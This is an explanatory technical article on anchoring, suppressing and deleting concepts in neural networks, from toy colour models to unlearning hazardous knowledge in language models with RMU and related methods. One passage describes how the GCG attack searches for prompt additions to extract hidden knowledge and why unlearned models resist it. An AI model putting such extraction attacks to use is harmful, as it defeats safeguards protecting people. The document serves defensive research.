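The colour transformer's schedules and weights had been added piece by piece, some of them from the autoencoder, and Fraser didn't know which were still necessary. Experiment 2.1.11, summarised on Manifund, tested this. Fraser first replaced schedules with constant weights and cut the number of passes over the training data, then searched over three of the remaining settings: the anchor's weight, the sharpness of the pooling that concentrates the anchor's pull on certain tokens, and the total repulsion.

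The anchor worked with a constant weight, and the model needed only half as many passes over the data. But the anti-subspace term still needed its schedule. Fraser compared it with a constant weight that gave the same total dose, meaning the same sum of weights over all the training steps:

$$\text{dose} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_{\text{repel}}(t)$$

For example, a weight of 0.2 for the first half of training and 0 for the second half gives the same dose as a constant 0.1. But with the constant weight, the model lost its grading, the pattern in which redder colours lie closer to the anchor. So the timing of the repulsion matters as well as the amount, which fits the results of experiment 2.1.8.

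A likely reason is that reddish colours rarely have labels. The anchor barely pulls on orange, so a constant repulsion keeps pushing it off the axis until training ends. If the repulsion fades, the task loss can move orange back to a position between red and the unrelated colours. Fraser hasn't reported testing this explanation. It's also unclear from the published summary whether a weaker constant repulsion would have preserved the grading.

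These results narrow the claim that every weight has to change during training. The difference between the two networks may come from their size. In a four-dimensional bottleneck, the network can hardly move red without rotating all the other colours, so the timing of the anchor's strongest pull may matter. The transformer's activations have 64 dimensions, which leaves red more room to move independently. The transformer also has no separation term, which removes one source of conflict.

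### Automatic ways to balance losses

Researchers who train one network on several tasks face a similar balancing problem and have developed methods that set the weights automatically. Fraser and Wielopolski mention none of them, and no published SCA experiment appears to have used one. Three well-known approaches would probably behave quite differently here.

Uncertainty weighting treats each loss as a noisy measurement and learns how noisy it is. Noisier losses get less weight. In its simplest form, the total loss is

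$$L = \sum_k \left( \frac{L_k}{2\sigma_k^2} + \log \sigma_k \right)$$

where training adjusts each σ along with the network's own weights. The logarithm prevents the method from making every σ huge, which would otherwise reduce the loss to almost nothing. For a given loss Lₖ, the best value of σₖ² is Lₖ itself, so the loss gets a weight of 1/(2Lₖ). The smaller a loss becomes, the more weight it gets.

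Raising the weight as the loss falls is wrong for repulsion. If activations were spread evenly over the sphere in five dimensions, the average anti-subspace loss for one axis would be 0.2, and its weight would be 2.5. Once the axis was nearly clear and the loss had fallen to 0.02, the weight would be 25. The hand-made schedule instead lowers the weight at that point to let red onto the axis.

GradNorm balances the sizes of the gradients. For each term, it measures

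$$G_k = \lVert \nabla_\theta (\lambda_k L_k) \rVert$$

on a group of weights θ that all the terms share, and adjusts the λs to bring these sizes closer to a target. The target is higher for losses that have fallen more slowly since the start of training, so no term lags too far behind the others.

Rare labels would cause problems for GradNorm, because only about one batch in 18 contains a labelled red and the anchor's gradient is zero in the others. GradNorm would respond by raising the anchor's weight, unless a developer averaged the measurements over many batches. It is also designed to balance the terms, whereas reserving an axis seems to require repulsion to dominate first and the anchor later.

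Constrained optimisation comes closest to what the hand-made schedule does. The developer sets a limit εₖ for each added loss instead of a weight, and trains the network to do its task as well as it can within those limits. Each loss has a multiplier μₖ, which acts as its weight and changes after every step:

$$\mu_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu_k + \eta\,(\Omega_k - \varepsilon_k)\big)$$

Here η controls how quickly the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the loss is above its limit and falls once the loss is below it, so repulsion would grow while other colours occupied red's axis and weaken after they left. The limits are also easier to interpret than weights. For instance, a limit of 0.02 on the anchor loss allows a labelled red to lie about 11 degrees from the anchor.

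This method can fail if the network can't meet the limit. Red adds to the anti-subspace loss when it sits on the reserved axis, so a limit of zero would conflict with the anchor, and the multiplier would keep rising until it damaged the task. A developer would have to set the limit high enough to allow for the concept's own contribution to the loss, which means estimating how common the concept is in the data. Even so, this seems the most promising of the three methods to try with SCA.

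### Whether the search is too complex

*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* answers an objection that varying the weights makes the search for good settings extremely complex. Fraser considers the number of extra settings manageable, at three or four keyframes per term, and expects language models to need schedules of similar complexity.

Even ten keyframes can be a lot to tune, because each has a step and a weight. Trying three values for each of those 20 numbers would take about 3.5 billion runs. In practice, several of the weights are zero, and Fraser and Wielopolski adjusted the rest by watching how the activations moved during training. But that relies on being able to see the activation space. A few plots can show five dimensions, but a language model's activations have thousands.

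The transformer survey gives a better answer to the objection. Fraser kept the anchor weight constant and fixed the shape of the repulsion schedule, which left three settings to search. A developer could search the same three, and trying five values for each would take 125 runs. An autoencoder run in *Experiment 2.9.1* took about 90 seconds on one processor core, so 125 such runs would take about three hours. For a large language model, 125 full training runs would be infeasible. The developer would have to tune a small model and hope that the settings carried over, which nobody has tested for SCA. Several anchors could also need several schedules.

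A developer also needs a way to tell which settings are better. One team writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, reports trouble improving a replacement for part of a transformer, with many possible settings for the loss and no clear measure for comparing them. The team turned to simpler experiments that each dealt with one part of the problem. For colours, Fraser can measure whether red reaches the anchor, whether the other colours stay in order and whether the model still does its task. The order will be harder to check for a concept such as deception, because there is no agreed scale of how deceptive a text is.

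The random start can also hide the effect of a setting. The 60 runs of *Experiment 2.9.1* all used the same schedule, but the score for how closely the damage from deleting red followed a colour's similarity to red ranged from 0.06 to 0.98. The equivalent score for suppression in *Experiment 2.4.1* stayed between 0.88 and 0.99. A developer who tried each reserved-axis schedule only once could mistake a lucky start for a better schedule.

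### A tuning procedure

The table below starts with the checks that take the least work. In the last column, "evidence" means Fraser compared alternatives or measured the effect, always in toy models. "Experience" means a choice worked but Fraser didn't test it separately.

| Step | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train without the added terms and record the task loss and where the concept lies. | Experience: Fraser uses this as the baseline for the transformer. |
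| 2 | Use the full range of data from the start. | Evidence: about a quarter of the curriculum runs crumpled, and none did with all the colours. |
| 3 | Add the anchor at a constant weight. Raise it until labelled examples line up, and stop before the task suffers. | Evidence from the transformer. The autoencoder seemed to need a changing weight. |
| 4 | If other concepts move towards the anchor, add strong early repulsion and reduce it later. | Evidence from the transformer for using a schedule. The autoencoder's exact timings come from experience. |
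| 5 | If the added losses stay high or deletion damages unrelated concepts, remove a term or enlarge the network. | Experience: *Experiment 2.9* changed several things at once. |
| 6 | Choose smooth or stepped changes for convenience. Lower the learning rate briefly at each sudden step. | Evidence: one comparison, which found no clear difference in the result. |
| 7 | Turn off the added terms shortly before training ends, then check that the concept has stayed in place. | Experience: both autoencoder schedules end this way. |
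| 8 | Repeat the best settings from several random starts. | Evidence: the 60 runs with a reserved axis varied widely. |
| 9 | Try a shorter training run. | Evidence: the transformer needed only half its passes over the data. |

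## Suppressing or deleting a concept that has been anchored

Once training has placed red on the first axis, a developer can remove it without searching for it. The developer can edit the activations while the model runs, which is reversible, but anyone who has the weights can leave the edit out. The developer can instead change the weights, which suits a model they plan to publish. Fraser and Wielopolski tested both on the colour autoencoder.

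### Suppression

Suppression subtracts the part of an activation z that lies along the concept direction v. The paper's main formula is

$$z' = z - (z \cdot v)\,v$$

For z = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and an anchor at (1, 0, 0, 0), the dot product is 0.6, so subtracting the component along the anchor leaves (0, 0.8, 0, 0). This vector has length 0.8, so it lies inside the unit sphere, where the decoder received no activations during training.

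The paper's appendix gives a more general version, in which a strength g depends on how closely the activation aligns with the concept:

$$z' = z - g(\alpha)\,(z \cdot v)\,v \qquad\qquad \alpha = \max(0,\; z \cdot v)$$

According to the appendix, the main experiments use g(α) = α and this removes the aligned part completely, but it does so only when α is 1. In the example above, it would remove 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and leave (0.24, 0.8, 0, 0). The code in *Experiment 2.4.1* instead sets the strength to 1 whenever alignment is positive, so it removes the full 0.6, as in the main formula.

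The code also differs from the main formula in how it handles negative alignment. *Experiment 2.1*, the notebook in which Fraser first defined these interventions, treats negative alignment as zero, so activations that point away from red stay unchanged. The main formula would reduce cyan, which sits near (−1, 0, 0, 0), to roughly the zero vector and damage it about as much as red. The finding that suppression spares cyan therefore depends on a detail that the main formula omits.

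The strength can also rise gradually from a threshold a to a maximum b:

$$g(\alpha) = b \left( \frac{\alpha - a}{1 - a} \right)^p \quad \text{for } \alpha \ge a, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With a = 0.5, b = 1 and p = 1, the strength for the example is 0.2, so suppression removes only 0.12. Activations more than 60 degrees from red don't change. A developer could use a threshold like this to protect loosely related concepts, but it would also leave more of the target in place. The published results all use constant strength.

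### Rotation

Fraser and Wielopolski call their other way of editing activations repulsion. It has nothing to do with the repelling loss terms used in training. It rotates an activation away from the concept and keeps its length at 1:

$$z' = m(\alpha)\,v + \sqrt{1 - m(\alpha)^2}\;u$$

Here u is the part of z perpendicular to v, rescaled to unit length, and m(α) is the alignment the activation should have afterwards. In the example, u is (0, 1, 0, 0). If m halves the alignment to 0.3, the result is (0.3, 0.95, 0, 0). This activation is still on the sphere, like those the decoder was trained on.

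The paper and the code also differ on the simplest choice of m. In the paper's formula, every activation above the threshold gets the same final alignment b. With a threshold of 0 and b = 0.5, an activation with an alignment of 0.1 would move towards red, to 0.5. The code in *Experiment 2.1* instead scales the alignment down in proportion, so 0.1 becomes 0.05. The notebook also offers smoother curves that leave weak alignments almost unchanged and flatten out for strong ones.

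When z points exactly along the anchor v, removing that part leaves nothing, so u has no direction and the rotation code picks one at random. Fraser warns in *Experiment 2.1* that this could send the activation somewhere the decoder doesn't recognise, and suggests choosing a default direction beforehand.

### Weight ablation

Ablation sets to zero the weights and bias with which the encoder writes to a coordinate d, and the weights with which the decoder reads from it:

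$$W_{\text{enc}}[d, :] = 0 \qquad b_{\text{enc}}[d] = 0 \qquad W_{\text{dec}}[:, d] = 0$$

This change takes effect before the rescaling step. Suppose the encoder originally produced (3, 4, 0, 0), which rescaling turned into (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). With the first coordinate ablated, it produces (0, 4, 0, 0), which becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Zeroing only the decoder's weights for the first coordinate would make the decoder ignore that coordinate, but it would still receive 0.8 in the second, as in the main suppression formula.

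Ablation therefore gives the same result as rotating an activation until it is perpendicular to red, except that ablation also acts on activations on the side opposite red. The table compares the example with its mirror image.

| Intervention | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) becomes | (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression, main formula | (0, 0.8, 0, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0, 0) |
| Suppression, as coded | (0, 0.8, 0, 0) | unchanged |
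| Suppression with g(α) = α | (0.24, 0.8, 0, 0) | unchanged |
| Rotation that halves the alignment | (0.3, 0.95, 0, 0) | unchanged |
| Rotation in *Experiment 2.4.1* | (0.01, 1.00, 0, 0) | unchanged |
| Ablation | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |

A developer can also prune the coordinate, which removes it from the network. In *Experiment 2.9.1*, pruning and ablation gave identical errors for every colour. Pruning hides that a coordinate is missing, but Fraser and Wielopolski expect the deleted concept to leave traces in the remaining coordinates. These traces may or may not be enough for someone to recover the concept.

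### What happened to the colours

The error is the average squared difference between the input and output over the three colour components, so it lies between 0 and 1. It was close to zero for every colour before any intervention. This table gives the increase in error for two networks, one trained with only attracting terms and one in which repelling terms reserved an axis for red. The figures come from *Experiment 2.4.1* and *Experiment 2.9.1*.

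| Colour | Attraction only: suppression | Attraction only: rotation | Attraction only: ablation | Reserved axis: suppression | Reserved axis: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.213 | 0.343 |
| Orange | 0.154 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.128 | 0.143 |
| Pink | 0.158 | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.103 | 0.124 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Magenta | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
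| Lime, purple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green, blue | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Teal | 0 | 0 | 0.140 | 0 | 0 |
| Azure | 0 | 0 | 0.153 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyan | 0 | 0 | 0.341 | 0 | 0 |
| Black, greys, white | 0 | 0 | 0 | up to 0.002 | up to 0.002 |

In the network without a reserved axis, suppression damaged red and its neighbours but left everything on the other side of the colour wheel intact. Ablation damaged both sides almost equally. Cyan was damaged as much as red, and teal and azure as much as orange and pink. *Experiment 2.8* points out that ablation acts on a whole dimension and can't target only its positive half.

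With a reserved axis, ablation no longer harmed cyan, teal or azure. Fraser and Wielopolski report that it removed red while preserving the other colours, but their summary table omits orange and pink, which lost more than a third as much accuracy as red did. A developer may want related colours to lose accuracy too, since orange is partly red. For a real hazard, the same effect could be a serious drawback, because deleting knowledge of nerve agents this way might also damage knowledge of pesticides, which are chemically similar.

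These results don't depend on the colour wheel that the "vibrant" labels produced. In a network with a red anchor and no other concept term, suppression raised red's error by 0.23 and left cyan's unchanged, while ablation raised red's by 0.33 and cyan's by 0.25.

### Deleting a concept with two dimensions

When a concept occupies a subspace, suppression sets all of that subspace's coordinates to zero, whatever their sign. Ablation zeroes the weights for each of those coordinates. Fraser and Wielopolski tried both on a network trained with only the "vibrant" labels, which confined strong colours to the first two dimensions.

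A simple guess is that a colour without its hue turns into the grey with the same average brightness, so red would become a dark grey of 1/3 and cyan a light grey of 2/3. The last column shows the error this would produce.

| Colour | Suppression | Ablation | If it became its average grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Lime | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Cyan | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Purple | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
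| Black, grey, white | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guess is about right for lime and purple but too low for red and cyan after ablation. But it fits the pattern in the pictures, where red, green and blue came out darker and yellow, cyan and magenta came out brighter. Fraser and Wielopolski explain this by the shape of the colour cube, where red, green and blue are nearer to black and the other three are nearer to white.

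Deleting the plane removes the whole colour wheel. To remove only one hue, the developer would need to anchor that hue or find its direction within the plane.

### Predicting the damage to red

Fraser and Wielopolski predicted red's error after each intervention. For suppression, they reasoned that an activation exactly at the anchor becomes the zero vector, so the decoder's output depends only on its biases, the constants that each layer adds. They assumed that this output would be middle grey:

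$$\frac{(1 - 0.5)^2 + (0 - 0.5)^2 + (0 - 0.5)^2}{3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The prediction holds only if red sits exactly at the anchor and the decoder returns middle grey when given a zero vector. Red was close to the anchor, but nothing in training enforces the second condition, because the decoder never receives a zero vector. The measured error rose by 0.28, 0.23 and 0.21 in the three networks with a red anchor. In the network with the smallest increase, suppressed red must have kept a little of its colour, because even the closest grey to red would give an error of 0.22.

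For ablation, they assumed that red would land in a random direction and that the decoder would turn it into a random colour, with each component equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Green and blue should be 0, so their squared errors are squares of random numbers in that range, which average 1/3. Red should be 1, and its squared distance from 1 also averages 1/3. The expected error is the mean of the three:

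$$\frac{1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A random direction on the sphere doesn't have to produce a random colour, and ablated red must lie at right angles to the red axis, which rules out some colours. More importantly, 1/3 is an average over many random colours, and a single one would typically differ from it by about 0.17. The measured values of 0.333 and 0.343 each come from one network, so their closeness to 1/3 is weak support for the reasoning.

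The first of these may have a different explanation. In the network without a reserved axis, the total error for ablated red was 0.33333334, which is the error when one component is completely wrong and the other two are exactly right. Red probably turned into black, yellow or magenta, each of which differs from it in a single component.

The values 1/4 and 1/3 are predictions of a typical error, based on assumptions about the decoder, though Fraser and Wielopolski call them theoretical bounds and describe the measured errors as approaching them. The measured errors of 0.284 and 0.343 are above 1/4 and 1/3 respectively, so neither value is an upper limit, and the suppression errors of 0.21 and 0.23 show that neither is a lower limit. The only strict upper limit is 1, which the error would reach if red came out as cyan.

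### Predicting the damage to other colours

The paper also predicts that after suppression, a colour's error should grow with the square of its similarity to red. The derivation has four steps:

1. Suppression moves an activation by its alignment with red, α. This is exact for activations on red's side of the sphere.
2. The decoder turns that movement into a proportional change in the output. This assumes that the decoder is roughly linear over the distance moved.
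3. The error is the square of the change in the output, up to a constant factor. This assumes that the reconstruction was almost perfect before.
4. The alignment α roughly equals the colour's similarity to red. This is an assumption about what training achieved.

Step 2 makes a strong assumption of local linearity. Suppression moves red a distance of 1, the full radius of the sphere, so the assumption has to hold across most of the space the decoder uses.

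For step 4, Fraser and Wielopolski built their own similarity measure from hue, saturation and brightness. Hue similarity falls linearly from 1 for red to 0 for hues 90 degrees away on the colour wheel, so it is 2/3 for orange, at 30 degrees, and 1/3 for yellow, at 60 degrees. The overall measure is lower for paler or darker colours and 0 for greys.

They tested the prediction with R², the share of the variation in errors explained by a straight-line fit to the squared similarities. In the selected network, R² was 0.99, which supports the overall pattern. But the fit allows any slope and intercept, so it doesn't test the size of the errors. It also tests all four steps together, so a departure in one could offset a departure in another. Fraser's proposal on Manifund describes suppression as "scaling as cos²θ", where θ is an angle inside the network, but the code compares errors with the similarity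 between colours as people describe them, not between activations.

For ablation, errors followed the cube of similarity more closely, with an R² of 0.98 in the selected network. Fraser and Wielopolski have only a hypothesis for this, that rescaling after the deletion changes activations in a more complex way than subtraction does. The geometry gives some support. Ablation moves an activation by a squared distance of

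$$\lVert z' - z \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\sqrt{1 - \alpha^2}$$

compared with α² for suppression. For weak alignments the two are almost the same, but the distance for ablation rises much faster near the anchor. The next table compares these curves with the measured increases, all as a share of red's.

| Similarity to red | Square | Cube | Ablation geometry | Measured, suppression | Measured, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
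| 1/3 (yellow, magenta) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.07, 0.03 |
| 2/3 (orange, pink) | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.54, 0.56 | 0.42, 0.36 |

If the decoder were linear, rescaling alone would produce a roughly cubic curve. So the hypothesis is plausible, but the cube is only an approximation, and the measured values for orange and pink lie above it. The exponent also varies between experiments. *Experiment 2.7.1* uses 2.3 to score the deletion of the hue plane, but the paper gives an argument only for an exponent of 2.

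The square also underestimates the damage from suppression to colours near red. Given red's error, it predicts an increase of 0.126 for orange and 0.032 for yellow, but the measured increases were 0.154 and 0.046, so the prediction for yellow was about a third too low.

### One network out of sixty

All the main results come from networks chosen after their results were known. For each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks that differed only in their random start. They discarded any network that another matched or beat on every criterion: R², reconstruction error and how well the activations followed the intended layout. This left 4 networks for suppression and 22 for ablation, and they took the one with the highest R² from each group.

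The filtering didn't affect the choice, because no network can beat the one with the highest R² of all 60 on that criterion, so that network always passes the filter. In effect, the researchers picked the best of 60 networks by the same measure they then reported.

| Intervention | R² of the selected network | Mean and standard deviation over 60 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, attraction only | 0.99 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.88 |
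| Ablation, reserved axis | 0.98 | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.06 |

Selecting the best network matters a lot for ablation but hardly at all for suppression, where even the worst network was good. Ablation had a mean R² of 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and since R² can't exceed 1, some networks must have done far worse than average. A developer could train 60 colour autoencoders and keep the best, but doing the same with large language models would be too expensive.

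Fraser and Wielopolski attribute the variation to the rescaling step, which redistributes whatever remains after deletion. In the selected network, for example, red has an anchor loss of 0.0033, which puts it about 5 degrees from the anchor, with a component of only 0.08 perpendicular to the red axis. Ablation deletes the component along the axis, and rescaling then stretches the remainder about twelve times to restore a length of 1. The loss terms didn't control the remainder's direction, so the random start may largely determine which colour red turns into. Anchoring red more tightly would make the remainder smaller and its direction more arbitrary.

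The paper therefore suggests giving both interventions an explicit fallback. One candidate is optimal ablation, a 2024 technique that replaces a removed component with an optimised constant instead of zero. Fraser later tried a similar approach after rebuilding the five-dimensional experiment in new software, and reported in a Manifund update that defining a redirection target for the deleted concept solved the problem of variance between random starts. The update gives no figures, so it is unclear how much variance remains.

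If the result holds, it would also make the damage to red easier to predict. A developer who sends red to middle grey can expect an error of 1/4 on red, as long as the decoder reproduces grey accurately, which it was trained to do. The prediction would no longer depend on what the decoder outputs for an input that was not in its training.

### Can side effects be bounded in advance?

Based on these experiments, Fraser claims in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* that SCA is one of the few techniques whose side effects are "bounded analytically from geometry" instead of being measured afterwards. The Manifund proposal and z0u's code repository go further, describing SCA as the only method of placing concepts during training that has this property.

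The claim is exactly right for activations at 90 degrees or more from the anchor. Suppression, as coded, doesn't change them, so the output can't change either, however complicated the decoder is. This explains the zeros for cyan and blue in the table. A developer could confirm them before intervening by running those colours through the encoder and checking the sign of one coordinate.

For a colour with some positive alignment, the geometry limits only how far the activation moves. A limit on the output also requires a limit on how much the decoder can magnify a movement. If it never magnifies distances by more than a factor L, and the original reconstruction was perfect, then

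$$\text{error after suppression} \le \frac{L^2 \alpha^2}{3}$$

With L = 2, the error for a colour with an alignment of 0.1 would be at most 0.013. With L = 10, the limit would be 0.33, which is as large as the error from deleting red and therefore too large to be useful. Fraser and Wielopolski don't calculate L for their decoders. They instead report the squared relation, which describes the average trend across colours, and orange and yellow both exceeded it. The distance formula above would give a similar limit for ablation, but that limit would have to cover both sides of the axis.

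A bound like this would also work for directions that researchers find after training. With a steering vector for an ordinary model, they can measure how strongly other inputs align with it and calculate how far suppression would move their representations. Anchoring helps by making those alignments small for unrelated concepts and by giving some reason to think that the direction captures the intended concept.

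An upper limit on the damage to blue does not show how well red has been removed. That would require a lower limit on red's error. The geometry allows ablated red to land on a colour that the decoder turns into something reddish. For someone removing a dangerous capability, this gap is the more important one, and a redirect target is the most promising way to close it.

The colour grid also makes the alignments easy to check, because it covers the whole range of inputs. For a language model, a developer could measure alignment only on a sample of texts, and a text outside the sample might align with the concept unexpectedly. SCA makes side effects easier to predict, but it has not yet produced a proven numerical bound on them for any concept partly aligned with the anchor.

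### Interventions on transformers

As of November 2026, Fraser had anchored red in a transformer but had not published any attempt to suppress or delete it there. Fraser plans to run those tests in the project's next stage, according to the Manifund update, and expects suppression to make the model answer equations involving red almost at random without affecting its answers to other equations.

Suppressing one concept without affecting others should be easier in a transformer in one respect, because its activations have more dimensions. In 64 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.125, so suppressing one would move an activation along the other by at most about an eighth of the activation's length. In 4,096 dimensions, the figure would be about 0.016. Side effects on unrelated concepts could be small even without a reserved axis, unless later layers magnify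 them.

The harder problem is that a transformer has no bottleneck. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* leaves open whether the model could bypass an intervention through its residual connections or attention. If a developer suppressed red only after the embedding layer's output had been copied elsewhere, the answer could still be purple. Suppressing the same axis at every layer and position would block the routes that use that axis, but not any that represent red differently.

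Rescaling may complicate suppression too. Fraser's transformer also returns activations to length 1, so a later layer could stretch a suppressed activation back to full length. Suppression would then behave more like ablation and share its sensitivity to small remainders.

z0u's repository describes a further test planned for the project, in which the model would judge equations as well as complete them. After suppression, the model should fail to complete "red + blue" but still recognise whether "red + blue = purple" is true. This stands in for a model that can recognise a harmful behaviour but can't produce it. The test would only work if the two tasks used red in different ways, because removing red from every layer would presumably leave the model unable to judge the equation either.

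## Redirecting a trained model's activations on selected texts

Researchers have already applied activation losses to trained language models, mostly for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. In representation misdirection, a developer chooses two sets of texts, a forget set and a retain set. The developer then fine-tunes the model to move its activations on the forget set to a target vector and to keep its activations on the retain set close to those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the original.

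The loss has two parts:

$$L = \alpha_f \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in F} \lVert h(x) - t \rVert^2 + \alpha_r \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in R} \lVert h(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert^2$$

F and R are the forget and retain sets, 𝔼 means the average over a set, t is the target, and the two αs weight the terms.

The forget term looks like SCA's anchor term, but it is meant to put activations where later layers can't use them, whereas an anchor keeps a concept usable. The target has a length as well as a direction because the method doesn't rescale activations to length 1. SCA has no equivalent of the retain term because it starts from an untrained network, which has no earlier activations to preserve.

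### From a novice's activations to a random vector

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces several thousand multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what someone would need to build a weapon, but leave out the most sensitive details. Each has four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. A good unlearning method should bring a model close to that score without lowering its results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

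Their first method, CUT, tried to give the model a novice's activations. For a keyword such as "bioterrorism", they took the model's activation on a prompt calling it a novice and subtracted its activation on a prompt calling it an expert. The target for each hazardous text was the model's original activation on that text plus a multiple of this difference. They computed the loss at one layer and trained only that layer and the two before it, which saved enough memory to train a 34-billion-parameter model.

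Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent in biology and from 42.9 to 24.9 per cent in cybersecurity, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. The larger Yi-34B also dropped to near chance on both subjects, but its MMLU score fell more, by 3.9 points. Accuracy also fell on 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues had withheld as too sensitive to publish.

The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* replaced CUT with RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. RMU has a simpler target, t = c·u, where u is a random unit vector chosen once before training and c sets the target's length. Every hazardous text gets the same target, which has no intended meaning.

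A forum post, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, compares a model's activations before and after RMU to see why it works. The activations differ sharply from the layer where the loss is applied onward, and their norm also jumps at that layer. The post attributes this to the model learning to add a large junk vector to the residual stream on hazardous text but not on other text.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, reached a similar view by analysing the model's output. If every hazardous text has nearly the same activation at one layer, the later layers receive almost no information about what the text says. They predicted that this would make the model less confident in the tokens it produced, and their measurements on Zephyr-7B matched this prediction.

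The same reasoning explains why RMU resists GCG, an attack that searches for words to add to a prompt by following gradients from the output back to the input. When changing the prompt barely changes the activation, those gradients are close to zero and can't guide the search. Li and colleagues had seen this resistance with CUT on Yi-34B, using one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. GCG extracted answers from the original model in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. This is evidence that GCG can't extract the knowledge, which may still be in the weights.

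### Setting the layer, scale and weights

The right length for the target depends on the layer. Dang and colleagues applied RMU to different layers of Zephyr-7B with the target length, c, fixed at 6.5. RMU worked well from layer 3 to layer 10 but poorly from layer 11 onwards. In the early layers, activations on the forget set started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards it during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, and their length hardly changed.

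A likely reason is that RMU trains only three layers. Those layers can easily add a large vector to the residual stream, but to shorten an activation they have to cancel what earlier layers have written, which differs for every text.

Dang and colleagues therefore made the target's length depend on the text. Their method, adaptive RMU, uses

$$t(x) = \beta \, \lVert h_{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert \, u$$

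With β = 5, an activation of length 20 gets a target of length 100, whereas RMU's target would still have length 6.5. They tried values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 for β and reported results for 5. These are the accuracies at layer 7, in per cent:

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

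At this layer, the adaptive version isn't clearly better. RMU was already within four points of chance on both subjects, and adaptive RMU lost another 1.8 points on MMLU. But adaptive RMU also works in later layers, where it reduced accuracy by a further 15.6 per cent in biology and 9.6 per cent in cybersecurity on average. Developers also no longer have to search for a new c at every layer.

For plain RMU, their results suggest measuring the typical length of forget-set activations at the chosen layer and setting c above it. Raising c removes knowledge faster but eventually lowers MMLU scores too.

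The retain weight was 1,200 and the forget weight was 1, but the two losses start from very different values. The retain loss starts at zero because the model is initially identical to the reference model, while the forget loss for a short activation starts at about 6.5², or 42. With these weights, moving a retain-set activation by a distance of 0.19 adds as much to the total loss as leaving a forget-set activation where it was. Training ran for 500 steps, with four texts per batch and a learning rate of 0.00005.

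Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 to stop models from producing harmful output, avoid the problem of scale by having no target vector. On harmful text, the loss is

$$\Omega_{\text{break}} = \max\big(0,\; \cos(h(x),\, h_{\text{ref}}(x))\big)$$

The loss reaches zero once the new activation is at right angles to the original. A cosine doesn't depend on length, so the same loss can act at any layer without a new value of c. A retain term again keeps activations on ordinary text close to the reference model's. The loss moves activations on harmful text away from their old direction but doesn't determine where they end up, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to control the representation.

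### Choosing a concept as the target

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) went back to using a meaningful target, as in CUT. They reasoned that a large concept vector should suppress hazardous knowledge as well as a random one does, and should also produce the behaviour associated with the concept. If so, a developer could choose what a model does instead of answering hazardous questions.

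They tested two targets, both with the usual retain term. Representational addition adds a multiple of the concept direction v to the original activation:

$$t_{\text{add}}(x) = h_{\text{ref}}(x) + c\,v$$

Representational ablation subtracts a multiple of the activation's component along v:

$$t_{\text{ablate}}(x) = h_{\text{ref}}(x) - c\,\big(h_{\text{ref}}(x) \cdot v\big)\,v$$

To find v, they trained a linear probe to distinguish two sets of prompts, such as questions with true answers and questions with false ones, and rescaled the probe's weights to length 1. In the main experiments, they took activations from layer 7 and averaged them over all the tokens in a text.

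"Ablation" is a misleading name for the second target. When c is 1, it removes the component along v, exactly as suppression does. But the truth experiment on Zephyr-7B used a c of 50, which reverses the component and makes it 49 times as large. For example, if v lies along the first axis, an activation of (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) gets a target of (−29.4, 0.8, 0, 0).

The next table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy in per cent. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. In its multiple-choice version MC1, each question has one correct answer, while in MC2 it can have several.

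| Target | WMDP | MMLU | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.4 | 58.4 | 39.0 | 55.0 |
| Add a random direction | 25.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| Add the truth direction | 28.2 | 54.9 | 44.9 | 62.3 |
| Ablate a random direction | 50.2 | 57.7 | 38.6 | 55.6 |
| Ablate the truth direction | 32.9 | 52.0 | 26.1 | 40.0 |

Adding either direction removed most of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP measures. Only adding the truth direction made the model choose true answers more often, and ablating that direction made it choose them much less often. Adding the truth direction had a similar effect in Mistral-7B, where MC1 rose from 28.2 to 34.1 and WMDP fell from 55.7 to 25.0, though MMLU also fell by 6.6 points.

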